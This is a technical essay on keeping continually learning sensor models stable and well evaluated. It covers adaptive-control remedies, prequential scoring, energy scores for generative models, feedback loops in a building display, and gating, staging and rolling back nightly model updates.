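In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) considered practitioners' distrust of adaptive control justified, but also set out remedies for its failures.

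### Which fixes work for deep networks?

A dead zone stops updates while the error is below a threshold, usually set just above the expected noise. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) compares it to early stopping, in which engineers end training when the loss on separate data starts to rise. A program can apply a dead zone to any network by skipping updates, but it will also ignore real changes smaller than the threshold. A dead zone doesn't stop a runaway either. In the foyer at k = 1.1, the error is never below 20 visitors, so a threshold below that would never stop an update.

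Leakage, which machine-learning engineers call weight decay, pulls the weights back towards zero at every update. In the foyer, it has the same effect as Hardt's penalty. With a strength of 0.5, it makes the estimate at k = 1.1 settle at 50 instead of growing without limit. However, it also introduces an error when there is no loop (k = 0), making the estimate settle at 13.3 instead of 20.

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes e-modification, a variant that makes the pull proportional to the size of the prediction error. With a strength of 0.01 and g = 0.1, it would stop the runaway at 100 visitors and leave the estimate unbiased at k = 0. But at k = 0.5 the estimate would still settle at 40, where the prediction error is zero and the pull disappears.

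Leakage can still guarantee that a deep network's weights don't drift without limit. If each update shrinks all the weights by 0.01% and then changes them by a total distance of at most 0.001, their overall size can't stay above 10, whatever the architecture. Even with bounded weights, though, the network can make the system around it oscillate.

Probing signals restore excitation by deliberately varying the output. Suppose the foyer display switches at random between its brightness settings for 190 and 210 visitors. If the sensor counts 18 more people on average at the 210 setting, then k = 18/20 = 0.9 and x = 200 − 0.9 × 200 = 20. Because the switching is random, changes in the weather or the time of day don't bias the result.

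Estimating k by varying the brightness takes time and disturbs visitors somewhat. If individual counts vary independently by about 10, it takes 400 readings to estimate k to within about 0.05, and x could still be anywhere from 10 to 30. Larger changes in brightness would give a quicker answer but disturb visitors more. For a deep network, varying one output this way can reveal the loop gain, but it doesn't provide enough excitation to identify millions of weights.

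Mathematical guarantees for deep networks in such loops are limited. *A Historical Perspective* notes that most proofs for neural controllers assume that only the last layer is adjusted and the others stay fixed. The 2021 paper considered a fully trained network highly prone to bursting if the machine changed unexpectedly, and called the network's stability under those conditions an open problem.

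Newer methods update every layer. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random noise to the weight updates and reduces it as learning progresses. It proves that the errors eventually stay within a limit with a certain probability, which is weaker than proving that they disappear. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) explains that proofs for such controllers approximate the network as linear in its weights near their current values. It adds that symmetries among the weights can break the excitation condition. For example, in a common type of unit, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, so no data can determine their individual values.

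*End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that a falling prediction error does not prove that a deep network is learning stably. It proposes two remedies, excitation and a form of damping that works like leakage. The paper's experiments, including comparisons with networks trained offline, are still at the planning stage.

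## How can a model that never stops changing be evaluated?

A falling prediction error shows only that a model fits its latest readings. An operator needs more than one score, because they also need to know whether the model still handles earlier conditions, whether it generalises to data outside the stream, and whether its output is shaping the readings it learns from.

The office model that predicts warming from sunshine and occupancy illustrates the problem. The table gives the size of its error, in °C, after different kinds of training.

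| Training | Winter day | Summer day | Sunny day, empty office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer only | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Summer, then winter | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Both seasons mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In winter, a test on the latest readings can't distinguish a model that has forgotten summer from one that hasn't. Testing on an archived summer day reveals the forgetting. Testing on a combination that occurred in neither season, such as a sunny day in an empty office, measures generalisation. None of these tests would detect a feedback loop like the one in the foyer, where the display attracts the visitors that the model predicts.

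### Predict, score, then train

The usual way to measure how well a model tracks the present is test-then-train, which statisticians call prequential evaluation. The model predicts each reading before training on it, so no reading can influence its own forecast. *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) set out the approach, and Dawid's tutorial *Prequential Analysis* explains the name as a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of a dataset and tests on the rest, gives a weaker guarantee. On office data, it could use the 10:20 temperature to help predict the 10:10 temperature, and then do the reverse. Dawid points out that prequential evaluation rules this out.

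*On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, 2012) compares ways of combining the losses into a running score. The simplest is the average of all losses so far, but it responds slowly to change. Suppose a model that predicts whether the office will warm or cool is wrong 10% of the time over 100,000 readings, then 50% of the time over the next 1,000 because of a fault. The overall average is then only 10.4%, while the average over the latest 1,000 readings is 50%.

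A fading factor is a compromise in which the program multiplies the old total by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new loss. With a factor of 0.999, the average reaches 35% after the same 1,000 readings, and the program stores only two numbers instead of 1,000.

Gama and colleagues proved that all these averages approach the lowest achievable error if the readings are independent, their distribution never changes, the learner would find the best model given enough data, and any window is large enough. With independent right-or-wrong outcomes, 18,444 readings are enough to estimate the average error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. At one reading every ten minutes, that takes 128 days. Office readings aren't independent, and the office changes over four months, so the proof gives little assurance about a live stream.

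Some losses arrive late or not at all. The program can score a six-hour forecast only after six hours, and it can skip any reading that never arrives. But if the thermometer tends to fail above 30°C, the score leaves out most of the hottest hours.

### Scoring samples against a single reading

For a generative model, the loss has to compare many possible readings with the one that arrived. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reviews scoring rules that do this. A rule is proper if no forecast gets a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast gets a worse one. That paper treats higher scores as better. The examples here treat lower scores as better, as does most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

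One strictly proper rule is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the reading. It doesn't work for a GAN, which turns random numbers into readings through a neural network. A program can draw as many samples as it likes but has no practical way to calculate how probable a particular reading was. The discriminator's output is a poor substitute, because the discriminator changes every night along with the generator. *ESP* (2026), a method for generating actions, has the same difficulty with its generator and therefore uses the energy score, which needs only samples:

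ES = average ‖X − y‖ − ½ × average ‖X − X′‖

Here y is the reading, and X and X′ are independent samples from the model. For a single sensor, this is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) explains that the first term penalises samples far from the reading and the second rewards spread, so a model can't minimise the score by always producing one value.

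Suppose the office is equally likely to be at 19°C or 23°C, depending on whether the heating has come on. The table gives the scores of three generators.

| Generator's output | Score if the reading is 19°C | Score if the reading is 23°C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19°C and 23°C equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 21°C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always 23°C | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The generator that matches the real distribution of office temperatures has the best average score over many readings. Comparing average temperatures would not distinguish it from a generator that always produces 21°C, since both average 21°C. A single reading can also mislead, because a generator that always produces 23°C gets a perfect score whenever the office is at 23°C.

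The second term underestimates the spread if the program averages over all pairs, including each sample's zero distance to itself, and the error is largest when there are few samples. With four samples, the correct generator would score 1.25 on average instead of 1, while the one stuck at 21°C would still score 2. The version in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) leaves out the self-pairs, which removes this bias against varied output.

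### Thousands of sensors at once

With many sensors, programs often calculate the CRPS for each one and add up the results, which ignores how the sensors vary together. Suppose two neighbouring rooms are always either both one degree above average or both one degree below. A generator that always makes one room warm and the other cool gets a total CRPS of 1, the same as a correct generator. The energy score for the pair is 1.29 for the wrong generator and 0.71 for the correct one.

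That difference nearly vanishes in a large building. Suppose the two rooms are part of a system with 4,800 sensors, and both generators correctly reproduce the other 4,798 as independent noise with a spread of 1. Their energy scores would both be about 49 and differ by about two millionths.

*Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues, 2021) describes scores that are better suited to spatial data. One approach is to score small patches of neighbouring sensors, but this misses links between distant ones. The variogram score compares the differences between pairs of sensors, so it would detect the error in the two rooms. But it wouldn't change if the generator made every room 5°C too warm, so an operator needs a second score to check the overall temperature.

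Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained generators to minimise prequential scores, without a discriminator. On two simulated chaotic systems and a global weather dataset, these networks represented uncertainty better than GANs and needed less tuning. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) uses the same approach for weather forecasts because GAN training is unstable and prone to mode collapse. *Prequential posteriors* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to updating a generative forecasting model as observations arrive.

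Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different periods, because some periods are easier to predict. Suppose a model scores 0.6 in a stormy week and 0.3 in a calm one, where lower is better, while simply repeating the last value scores 0.9 and 0.3. The model was a third better than the simple rule in the stormy week and no better in the calm one. Meteorologists call this relative measure a skill score. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the score they are based on is, so they are safer for reporting results than for training.

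Weather forecasters often compare their forecasts with climatology, the distribution of past values. Gneiting and Raftery note that its probabilities are reliable but often too spread out to be informative. A GAN that receives neither the time nor the latest readings, as seems true of the one in *The Heart*, can do little better than climatology.

### Good scores without any input

Carreira and colleagues' blind baseline was better than their trained network at labelling objects one step ahead but slightly worse four steps ahead, scoring 0.307 against the network's 0.328. For depth, where lower is better, the baseline did better at both distances, scoring 1.256 against 1.595 one step ahead and 1.649 against 1.655 four steps ahead. It was clearly worse at predicting pixels, with an error of .038 against .018 on the head-camera footage. How misleading an in-stream score is therefore depends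 on the task and on how far ahead the model predicts.

Carreira and colleagues point out that if someone turns off the lights for an hour, a network can get a good in-stream score by always producing black frames. Testing on separate video would expose this, but not every shortcut. They add that copying the latest input frame could do well at predicting pixels on both streams, because consecutive frames are similar in any video. The out-of-stream score should therefore be compared with a simple baseline too.

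The flaw also appears outside video. In *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013) found that a rule based only on the order of the data beat many leading classifiers on real streams.

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* how much a network can gain from this flaw. One of their streams contains photographs of 10,788 landmarks in chronological order. Repeating the previous photograph's label was correct half the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing.

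They then updated only the last layer of a pretrained network, using only the newest photographs. It labelled 82% of the next photographs correctly, but at the end of the stream its accuracy was only 5% on test photographs from the whole period. A network trained on random samples of all the photographs so far labelled only 34% of the next photographs correctly, but its accuracy on the whole period was 42%.

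To fix this, they tested each model on photographs from further along the stream. They increased the delay until repeating recent labels was no better than guessing, and stopped there so that real drift had little time to build up. The delay was 256 photographs for the landmark stream and 16,384 for a stream of 39 million holiday-style uploads to Flickr.

 The task on the Flickr stream was to work out where each photograph came from.

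With the delay, the network that trained only on the newest landmarks lost about 70 percentage points and fell behind networks that trained on random samples of all past data. When Hammoud and colleagues allowed only one update per batch, a method that never updated its network got the best result on the landmark stream (29%). It stored the pretrained network's codes for past photographs and looked up the two most similar ones.

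Choosing a delay is harder for a building, because similar readings return every day. Suppose the office is at 18°C for 12 hours and 24°C for the next 12, and this repeats daily. Repeating the last value is then always wrong at a delay of 12 hours and always right at a delay of 24 hours. The baselines should therefore include the temperature at the same time the day before.

A delay also changes what the test measures. An operator who needs forecasts ten minutes ahead can reasonably use the similarity between neighbouring readings, and should compare the model with the last-value rule at that range. The delayed score is a better test of whether the model has learned anything that lasts.

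### Failures that recover before the next test

Infrequent tests can miss failures that appear and then disappear. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) used replay to train networks on groups of image classes that arrived in sequence, and tested the networks after every update. When a new group arrived, accuracy on the old groups dropped sharply and then partly recovered, a pattern the researchers call the stability gap.

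In one experiment with 20 groups of five classes, the standard test at the end of training gave an average accuracy of 32.9%. But the lowest accuracy each earlier group reached during training averaged 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 updates instead of after each one missed the deepest drops and gave an average low of 3.6%. The gap also appeared with weight penalties and distillation, and it grew when consecutive groups were less alike.

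The office model shows how this can happen despite replay. Suppose it has learned summer, with a = 1.5 and b = 1.5, and each update now uses one winter day and one replayed summer day, with a step size of 0.1. At first the model fits the summer day exactly, so the replayed day produces no gradient and only the winter day changes the model. The prediction for a summer day falls from 3°C to 2.72°C in nine updates. As the error grows, the replayed day pulls the prediction back, and it reaches 2.96°C after 100 updates. An operator who tested only at the start and after 100 updates would find an error of 0.04°C and miss the earlier error of 0.28°C.

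A temporary drop in performance may not matter if a model trains overnight and its new weights are used only after training ends, but a controller that learns while it runs uses every intermediate version, including the worst. De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the data could cause such drops deliberately. To reduce the computation needed for constant testing, they used 1,000 test images per group.

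*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) describes a measure that, unlike these tests, needs no old data. The program makes several clones of the model, trains each one further on samples that clone generates, and compares the clones' combined predictions with the original's. For an office model with g = 0.1 and a fixed spread of 1.5°C, the clones' averages differ enough after 40 updates to give their combined output a spread of 1.77°C, a sign that each update overwrites earlier information. However, the generated samples contain only what the model already predicts, so a model that has completely forgotten summer conditions could still pass.

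### Is alignment with a nightly baseline enough?

Joukhadar and colleagues consider *The Heart*'s GAN converged when the daytime map of real and generated readings aligns with the baseline map of the last M days. This check is quick and would expose a GAN that still produced noise, but a GAN with serious faults could pass it.

The baseline moves with the data. Suppose M is 30 and a thermometer drifts upwards by 0.01°C a day. After a year it reads 3.65°C too high. The readings behind the baseline are on average about 15 days old, so today's reading is never more than about 0.16°C above their average. The GAN could match the baseline every night while both drifted with the faulty thermometer.

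The GAN also trains on the same days that form the baseline. If it memorised those days and reproduced them at random, it would align perfectly. A GAN that generated only ordinary Tuesday afternoons might also pass, because its points would fall on a small part of the baseline and the real readings on the daytime map could fill in the rest of the shape.

The map can also hide errors. Suppose each generated value is typically off by one unit after normalisation, independently of the others. Across 4,800 sensors, the generated state is then about 69 units from the correct one, but a linear map with three dimensions would typically show a distance of only 1.7 units. Isomap isn't linear, so its figure would differ.

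A stronger test would keep some days out of both the baseline and the GAN's training. The program could then compare generated readings with the real readings from those days, using energy scores for groups of neighbouring sensors. The difference between two real Tuesdays would show how close a match to expect. The makers don't report such a test, though an artwork may not need one.

### A test set-up for a live sensor model

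Since each test has blind spots, an operator needs several of them running alongside the model.

| Test | What it checks | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Last-value rule | Tracking | The rule scores as well as the model |
| Frozen copies of several ages | Benefit of updating | An old copy beats the current model |
| Dated archive of real readings | Forgetting and generalisation | Error on an earlier season rises |
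| Simulated streams with known drift | Response to change | The model follows an artificial sensor fault |
| Periods with the output off | Feedback | Error jumps when the output stops |

Comparing the current model with frozen copies is fair because they are all tested on the same readings, whether the week is easy or hard. Copies of several ages are useful because a day-old copy hardly differs from the current model during a slow fault, while a year-old copy has missed a year of real changes as well as the fault.

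The program should hold back whole days of the archive from training. If it held back random ten-minute readings instead, the model would still train on nearly identical ones from just before and after. Holding back every tenth day covers all the days of the week in turn.

Researchers can organise their archives around each drift when a benchmark's drifts are known. Cossu and colleagues save a copy of the model after each drift and test it on held-out data from every period. They also restart their running score at each drift so that earlier results don't affect it. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) sets aside the last 2,000 readings of each period for testing. In a real building, nobody knows exactly when drift occurs, so the operator has to organise the archive by calendar date.

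When real sensor data doesn't show when a change began, an operator can simulate a change with a known start. The operator takes recorded readings, adds a drift of 0.01°C per reading from a chosen moment, and trains a separate copy of the model on the result. *Don't Look Back in Anger* counts an alarm as correct only if it comes within 1,000 readings of an artificial change, which would be about a week of readings in the office. The operator can test many different faults this way, but the tests can't include faults that nobody has thought of.

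### Finding the loop by switching off the output

In the foyer example, where 20 people an hour would come without the display (x = 20) and k = 0.5, the model has settled at 40 with no in-stream error. If the counts are steady, the last-value rule and a copy of the model frozen last week also have no error.

A copy of the model saved before the display was in use predicts 20 when the actual count is 40, so its error is 20. Updating therefore appears to have helped, although the old copy is right about how many people would come without the display. Archived counts were also about 20, but they don't show why the count rose. Simulated streams don't help either, because recorded readings don't change in response to the model's output unless somebody programs them to.

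Switching off the display reveals the problem. The count falls to 20 while the model still predicts 40, an error of 20, which equals x. In general, the error with the output off is

x/(1 − k) − x = kx/(1 − k)

At k = 0.9, it would be nine times x. The operator can also calculate the loop gain from the two counts, since k = 1 − 20/40 = 0.5.

The program should pause training while the output is off. Otherwise, at g = 0.1, the model would adapt to the dark display and the error would halve within seven readings. The off-periods should come at random times, as with probing signals. Visitors may take time to respond, so the program should ignore the first readings after each switch.

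If individual counts vary independently by about 10, then 25 readings with the display off are enough to estimate x to within about 4 visitors.

Some outputs are too important to switch off. If a building needs heating in winter, for example, the operator could temporarily replace the model's output with a fixed schedule. The readings would then show how the building behaves under that schedule, and the operator could measure the loop gain by comparing two schedules.

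### What one building and one history leave open

Switching off the output for a few hours measures only the model's short-term influence. If people have got used to meeting in the foyer, they will still come when the display is off, and the operator will count them as visitors who would have come anyway. To measure that lasting effect, the operator would need to compare the building with a nearly identical one that never had the display.

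An example in the paper by Sinha Roy and colleagues shows why a longer stream doesn't solve this kind of problem. Every reading is the sum of fresh noise and a fixed value drawn at random once, at the start. A model that estimates the average converges to that fixed value, even though the average over all possible histories is zero. The fixed value is the best constant forecast for this stream, but no amount of data from the stream can show how much that value would vary between histories or between buildings.

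Dawid argues in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* that a system should be assessed only on the forecasts it made and the outcomes that occurred, not on how it might have behaved had the outcomes been different. This is a reasonable standard for judging how well *The Heart* tracks its own building, but it doesn't test whether the same training method would work in a different building, or would have worked in Melbourne after an unusual first year.

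Rare conditions also provide few tests. If a model gets through five winters without a failure, its chance of failure could still be as high as 45% per winter, because a model with that failure rate would get through all five about one time in twenty. Comparing two ways of updating a model is also slow when the model's output affects later readings. Only one version can control the heating at a time, and the other has to learn from readings that the active version has influenced.

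## When should an update be accepted, and when is a frozen model better?

After testing a newly trained model, an operator must decide whether to replace the old weights with the new ones. Some operators never update, while others update after every reading. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, treats these as the two ends of a scale, with periodic retraining in between.

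The earlier figures for daily sales supported retraining every few weeks, in the middle of this scale. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* also found that monthly retraining for weekly sales took much less computation without a significant loss of accuracy. According to *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, forecasts that give a range of outcomes need slightly more frequent retraining than single-number forecasts. That probably applies to generative models too, since they also have to get the spread of outcomes right.

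### The case for never stopping

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far larger than any model of it. No fixed set of weights can be right everywhere, so a model should keep adjusting to its current surroundings. Sutton goes further in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying that "all learning is continual". *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that an environment containing an agent always has greater capacity than the agent, which is a reason to expect this limit on models to last.

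A small model can gain from constant updates, as in the office that stays at 18°C for twelve hours and at 24°C for the next twelve. The best fixed prediction is the average, 21°C, which is always wrong by 3°C. With g = 0.1, a model that updates after every reading is wrong by 6°C just after each change, but by only 0.83°C on average. However, a larger model that also received the time of day could predict both halves correctly with fixed weights. Sutton and Javed's argument is therefore strongest for changes that no practical model could have learned in advance, such as a new heating system.

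*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts Sutton and Javed's view that some part of an agent must keep changing with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. If that hypothesis holds, broad enough training could converge on the underlying structure of reality, and an agent could handle new situations without further learning. Both are conjectures about what larger models will be able to do. Even if Sutton and Javed are right, the part that changes could be a memory or a small added module instead of the large model's weights.

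Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a unit-resetting method he developed with Dohare and others. Their published experiments tested whether networks could keep learning, not whether they retained old skills, so they don't show that forgetting is curable. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial stake, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

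Industry provides better evidence that continued training can help. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept entering production while earlier ones stayed in use, and the machines produced too much data to keep it all. Continual learning, combined with a method for making robust decisions under uncertainty, reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the baselines.

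Those baselines included plain fine-tuning and online learning, which also keep changing the weights, and separate models for each configuration. The Bosch result therefore mainly supports protecting old knowledge during updates. It is weaker evidence that updating is better than freezing the model. The models predict maintenance needs, so they are not generative.

Sen, Nielsen and colleagues, in *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things*, found something similar with sensor data from metal-cutting machines. Networks trained only on new data forgot the old, while those that replayed part of the old data did better than those that replayed all of it. In their system, an engineer starts each update and chooses which version to deploy. These networks predict tool wear and faults, so they aren't generative either.

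### Freezing the large model and training a small part

In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) kept two generative models frozen and trained only a small steering module. One frozen model was a robot policy that turned random noise into movements, and the other was a world model that predicted how the scene would respond. The steering module selected among the policy's possible movements by choosing the noise that went into it.

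While the module learned a new task, the world model generated sequences of earlier tasks from a few stored opening images. The training loss increased when the module steered differently from its predecessor in those sequences. The world model's weights never changed, unlike those of REGEN's generator, so the quality of this rehearsal didn't decline as tasks accumulated.

The table shows average success on eight tasks after the system had learned them in sequence. The policy could already attempt all eight tasks in the CALVIN simulation, but the LIBERO tasks were new to it.

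| What learned | CALVIN (%) | LIBERO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.7 | 10.4 |
| Small adapters inside the policy (LoRA) | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Steering module, no rehearsal | 63.6 | 16.9 |
| Steering module, stored replay | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| Steering module, frozen world model | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| A separate steering module per task | 81.8 | 91.3 |

Even with the policy frozen, the steering module lost 78.3 percentage points on the LIBERO tasks after learning them when it was trained without rehearsal. The LoRA runs also had no rehearsal, so comparing against them exaggerates the advantage of freezing. In a separate test on CALVIN, adapting all the policy's weights to a single task lowered average success over all eight tasks by 43.9 points without rehearsal and by 12.7 with it. Steering lowered average success by 5.3 points without rehearsal and raised it by 1.6 points with rehearsal.

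Replaying stored images worked about as well as the frozen world model but required storing about 59,000 images on LIBERO instead of 400. Separate modules did best, though the system needed the current task specified. A building could similarly have one module per season, but a program would have to choose one during a cold week in May.

The world model's sequences weren't very accurate, but they were good enough for rehearsal, which only has to show situations like those in the old tasks. Policies trained on its imagined versions of LIBERO demonstrations succeeded 19.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for policies trained on the real ones. A frozen generator of last year's sensor readings could supply rehearsal data for a building, but it would keep producing readings from the old heating system after engineers had replaced it.

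On a real robot arm, steering with rehearsal raised success on three tasks by an average of 30 points, compared with 15 without rehearsal. Each average comes from only 20 attempts per task.

Another option is to freeze all the weights and update only the context. In *Bridging Streaming Continual Learning via In-Context Large Tabular Models*, Lourenço, Gama and colleagues describe networks that take a table of labelled examples as input and use it to classify a new row. A program keeps a compact summary of the stream and supplies it as the table. It can include recent rows to help the model adapt and older rows to help it retain earlier patterns. In the group's earlier work, a pretrained model called TabPFN, used this way, beat leading streaming methods on seven standard benchmarks.

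Some of these models accept more than 500,000 rows, which is about nine and a half years of data at 144 rows a day. But the benchmarks measured classification, so they don't show whether a frozen model with a changing context can generate realistic sensor readings.

*Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) combines a frozen forecasting model with a small forecaster that trains online. A weighting rule adjusts how much each contributes. The combination consistently improved forecasts across several large models. A small added part is also easy to disable. Giving the online forecaster zero weight leaves the original forecast, and feeding the robot policy ordinary random noise restores its original behaviour.

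*Hypnos* (2026) describes a device that learns lightly during use and consolidates what it has learned while charging. The device reached 78.6% accuracy on an object-recognition benchmark, 3.4 points above the best earlier small-device system of comparable speed.

### When updating makes a good model worse

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows that training only a small part of a model can do more damage than updating all of it. The researchers updated two driving planners on seven groups of scenarios from real driving logs, one group at a time, and tested them in simulation. One of the planners, Diffusion Planner, is generative.

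In the main run, Diffusion Planner's driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.538 when training changed all its weights, and to 0.318 when training changed only adapters equal to 0.61% of the network. Adapters work inside the network, so a few weights can affect every output. Most of the drop came from a single group of scenarios. Adding stored replay kept the score at 0.828.

Across 24 runs with different update methods, task orders and random seeds, no method measurably improved on the original planner. All eight updated planners tested on a larger set of scenarios scored below it. Training on all the groups together recovered much of the loss but didn't beat the original either, so training on them in sequence wasn't the only problem.

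The experiment's design favoured freezing, however, because Li and colleagues created the sequence by regrouping existing logs. Roads and traffic didn't change over time, so the original planner didn't go out of date. At Bosch, by contrast, new configurations kept entering production. Updating is more likely to be worth the risk when a building gets new equipment than when its model is only receiving more examples of familiar days.

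### Testing a candidate before it takes over

Each night, a system can train a copy of the live model while the original keeps running. The copy, called the candidate, replaces the live model only if it passes a set of checks.

The program should screen new readings before training, because the readings used to test accuracy can have the same faults. Suppose a thermometer begins reading 2°C too high in the morning. A candidate model trained on the morning's readings will score better than the live model on the afternoon's readings, because both sets contain the same error. Comparing the thermometer with a second sensor can reveal the fault. The program should set suspicious readings aside rather than delete them, since they might come from a real heating failure.

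Holding back readings for testing slows the model's adaptation. If the program reserves yesterday's readings for testing, the candidate learns only from earlier days, so the live model is always at least a day behind.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested an acceptance gate for updates to robot skills. The gate ran the candidate and the live version for 30 fresh episodes each, and accepted the candidate only if its average reward stayed within 10% of the live version's. It rejected all 12 harmful updates introduced across four runs, three in each.

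In runs without the gate, a rollback rule restored the previous version when performance fell by more than 15%. The rule caught every harmful update in three runs but none in the fourth, where the drops were too small to trigger it. The researchers had expected the gate to catch these updates, so the gate's perfect record doesn't show how it would handle subtler ones.

Losses within a 10% allowance can also compound. If five candidates in a row are each 10% worse than the version they replace, all five pass, and performance ends at 59% of its original level. Comparing candidates with a fixed earlier version prevents this. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate that checks a small language model's accuracy on the held-out tests of every earlier release and allows a drop of at most 0.05.

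The allowed drop in accuracy may need to be smaller for a model that is already very accurate. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) reports that a system for improving small language models reversed an update that lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 99.3% to 98.5%. The update had more than doubled the error rate, from 0.7% to 1.5%.

The gate must also measure how well the model does its actual job. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a gate based on the error in predicted driving paths would have approved 6 of the 12 updated versions of PlanTF, the other planner. All six scored worse than the original in simulated driving. Similarly, an update could make a building model better at forecasting temperatures but worse at controlling the heating.

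Many individual results can change even when the average changes little. After a typical PlanTF update in the main run, 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the new group switched between passing and failing, although the overall pass rate fell by no more than six percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore count the scenarios that the deployed planner passed and the new one fails. Some switches are due to chance, since two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. Those 56 scenarios were also too few to reliably detect small changes in the driving score, because detecting an improvement of 0.05 would take about 440 to 630.

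A limit on the size of each update gives some protection against errors that the tests miss. A common measure of the difference between two models' outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Tharwat and colleagues used in their rehearsal penalty. For two bell curves with the same spread σ and averages m₁ and m₂, it is

(m₁ − m₂)²/(2σ²)

With the office model's spread of 1.5°C, a limit of 0.02 lets the average move by up to 0.3°C a night. If a new heating system raised the temperature by 2°C, the model would need seven nights to catch up. A fault that grew by 0.2°C a night would pass every night, so the program also needs a limit on the difference from a much older copy of the model.

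### Releasing in stages, and what rollback can't undo

Software companies often release a new version to a small share of users first, which is called canary deployment. A building's operator could first run the candidate without acting on its forecasts, then let it control one floor, and finally the whole building. The first stage can reveal bad forecasts but not how the candidate's output would affect the readings, because they still respond to the live model's output. Controlling one floor can reveal this feedback, though heat and people moving between floors would make it harder to compare that floor with the others.

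Drift also complicates staged release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data can shift during the comparison of the old and new versions, and that the new version may have learned from the same disturbance that prompted the update. Running both versions at once on similar floors, then swapping them, reduces the influence of the weather but doesn't help if the same fault affects the sensors on both floors.

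If a released model performs badly, the operator can restore a saved version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains that a rollback has to restore everything the model depends on, including how the program prepares its data. Suppose the program used to subtract 21°C from each reading before passing it to the model and now subtracts 22°C. If the operator restores only the old weights, the model will treat every reading as 1°C cooler than it is. A system that keeps learning also needs its earlier replay memory and optimizer state restored.

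Rolling back an update restores the old software but doesn't undo changes in the physical world. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) contrasts ordinary web services, where rollback means sending requests to the old version, with physical systems, where the program also has to recheck the current state. For example, a robot may have moved a box that the older version expects to find on the shelf.

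The archive also records the bad version's effects. In the foyer, 20 people an hour would come without the display and the loop gain is 0.5, so the model has settled at 40. If a faulty update makes it predict 60 for a week, the count rises to 50. After the rollback, the count returns to 40, but a 30-day training window now averages 42.3, so the next nightly training will start to push the restored model's predictions up again.

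If the archive records which version was running, the program can leave that week out of training, but this removes almost a quarter of the window. Any lasting effect on visitors' habits would still be in the data. Undoing a slow fault may also require a version saved months earlier.

### One night's decision for a building

In an invented example from late October, a building's live model has an average error of 0.50 on yesterday's readings and 0.60 on last winter's. Tonight's candidate scores 0.46 and 0.69, so its error is 8% lower on yesterday's readings and 15% higher on last winter's. Neither version has trained on the test readings, and the sensors passed screening.

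If the model only forecasts the next day, the decision depends on the share p of tomorrow's readings that will resemble last winter's. The candidate has the lower expected error if

0.04 × (1 − p) > 0.09 × p

which means p must be below 31%. If the model controls the heating and a winter error costs five times as much, because pipes could freeze, p must be below 8%. With a 20% share of winter-like readings, the operator would accept the candidate for forecasting and reject it for heating control.

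| Use of the model | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lights that reflect current conditions | Accept | A poor winter display does little harm |
| Next-day forecasts | Accept if p is below 31% | The expected error is lower |
| Heating control | Accept only if p is below 8% | Winter errors cost more |
| Generating a full year of readings | Reject | The winter samples would be worse |
| Detecting sensor faults | Wait | The candidate may be following a slow fault that passed screening |

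An 8% improvement on one day could be luck. If the two versions' daily scores typically differ by 10% by chance, averaging over nine independent days would reduce that variation to about 3%. But reserving nine recent days for testing would make the candidate slower to adapt. The operator also can't accept a 15% increase in winter error every night, since five in a row would roughly double it.

Before deciding, the operator can train another candidate with more winter days mixed in. If it keeps the improvement on yesterday's readings without getting worse on last winter's, no compromise is needed. If the conflict remains, the building may have changed. For example, if engineers replaced the heating in September, last winter's readings come from a system that no longer exists, and a worse score on them is not a good reason to reject the candidate.
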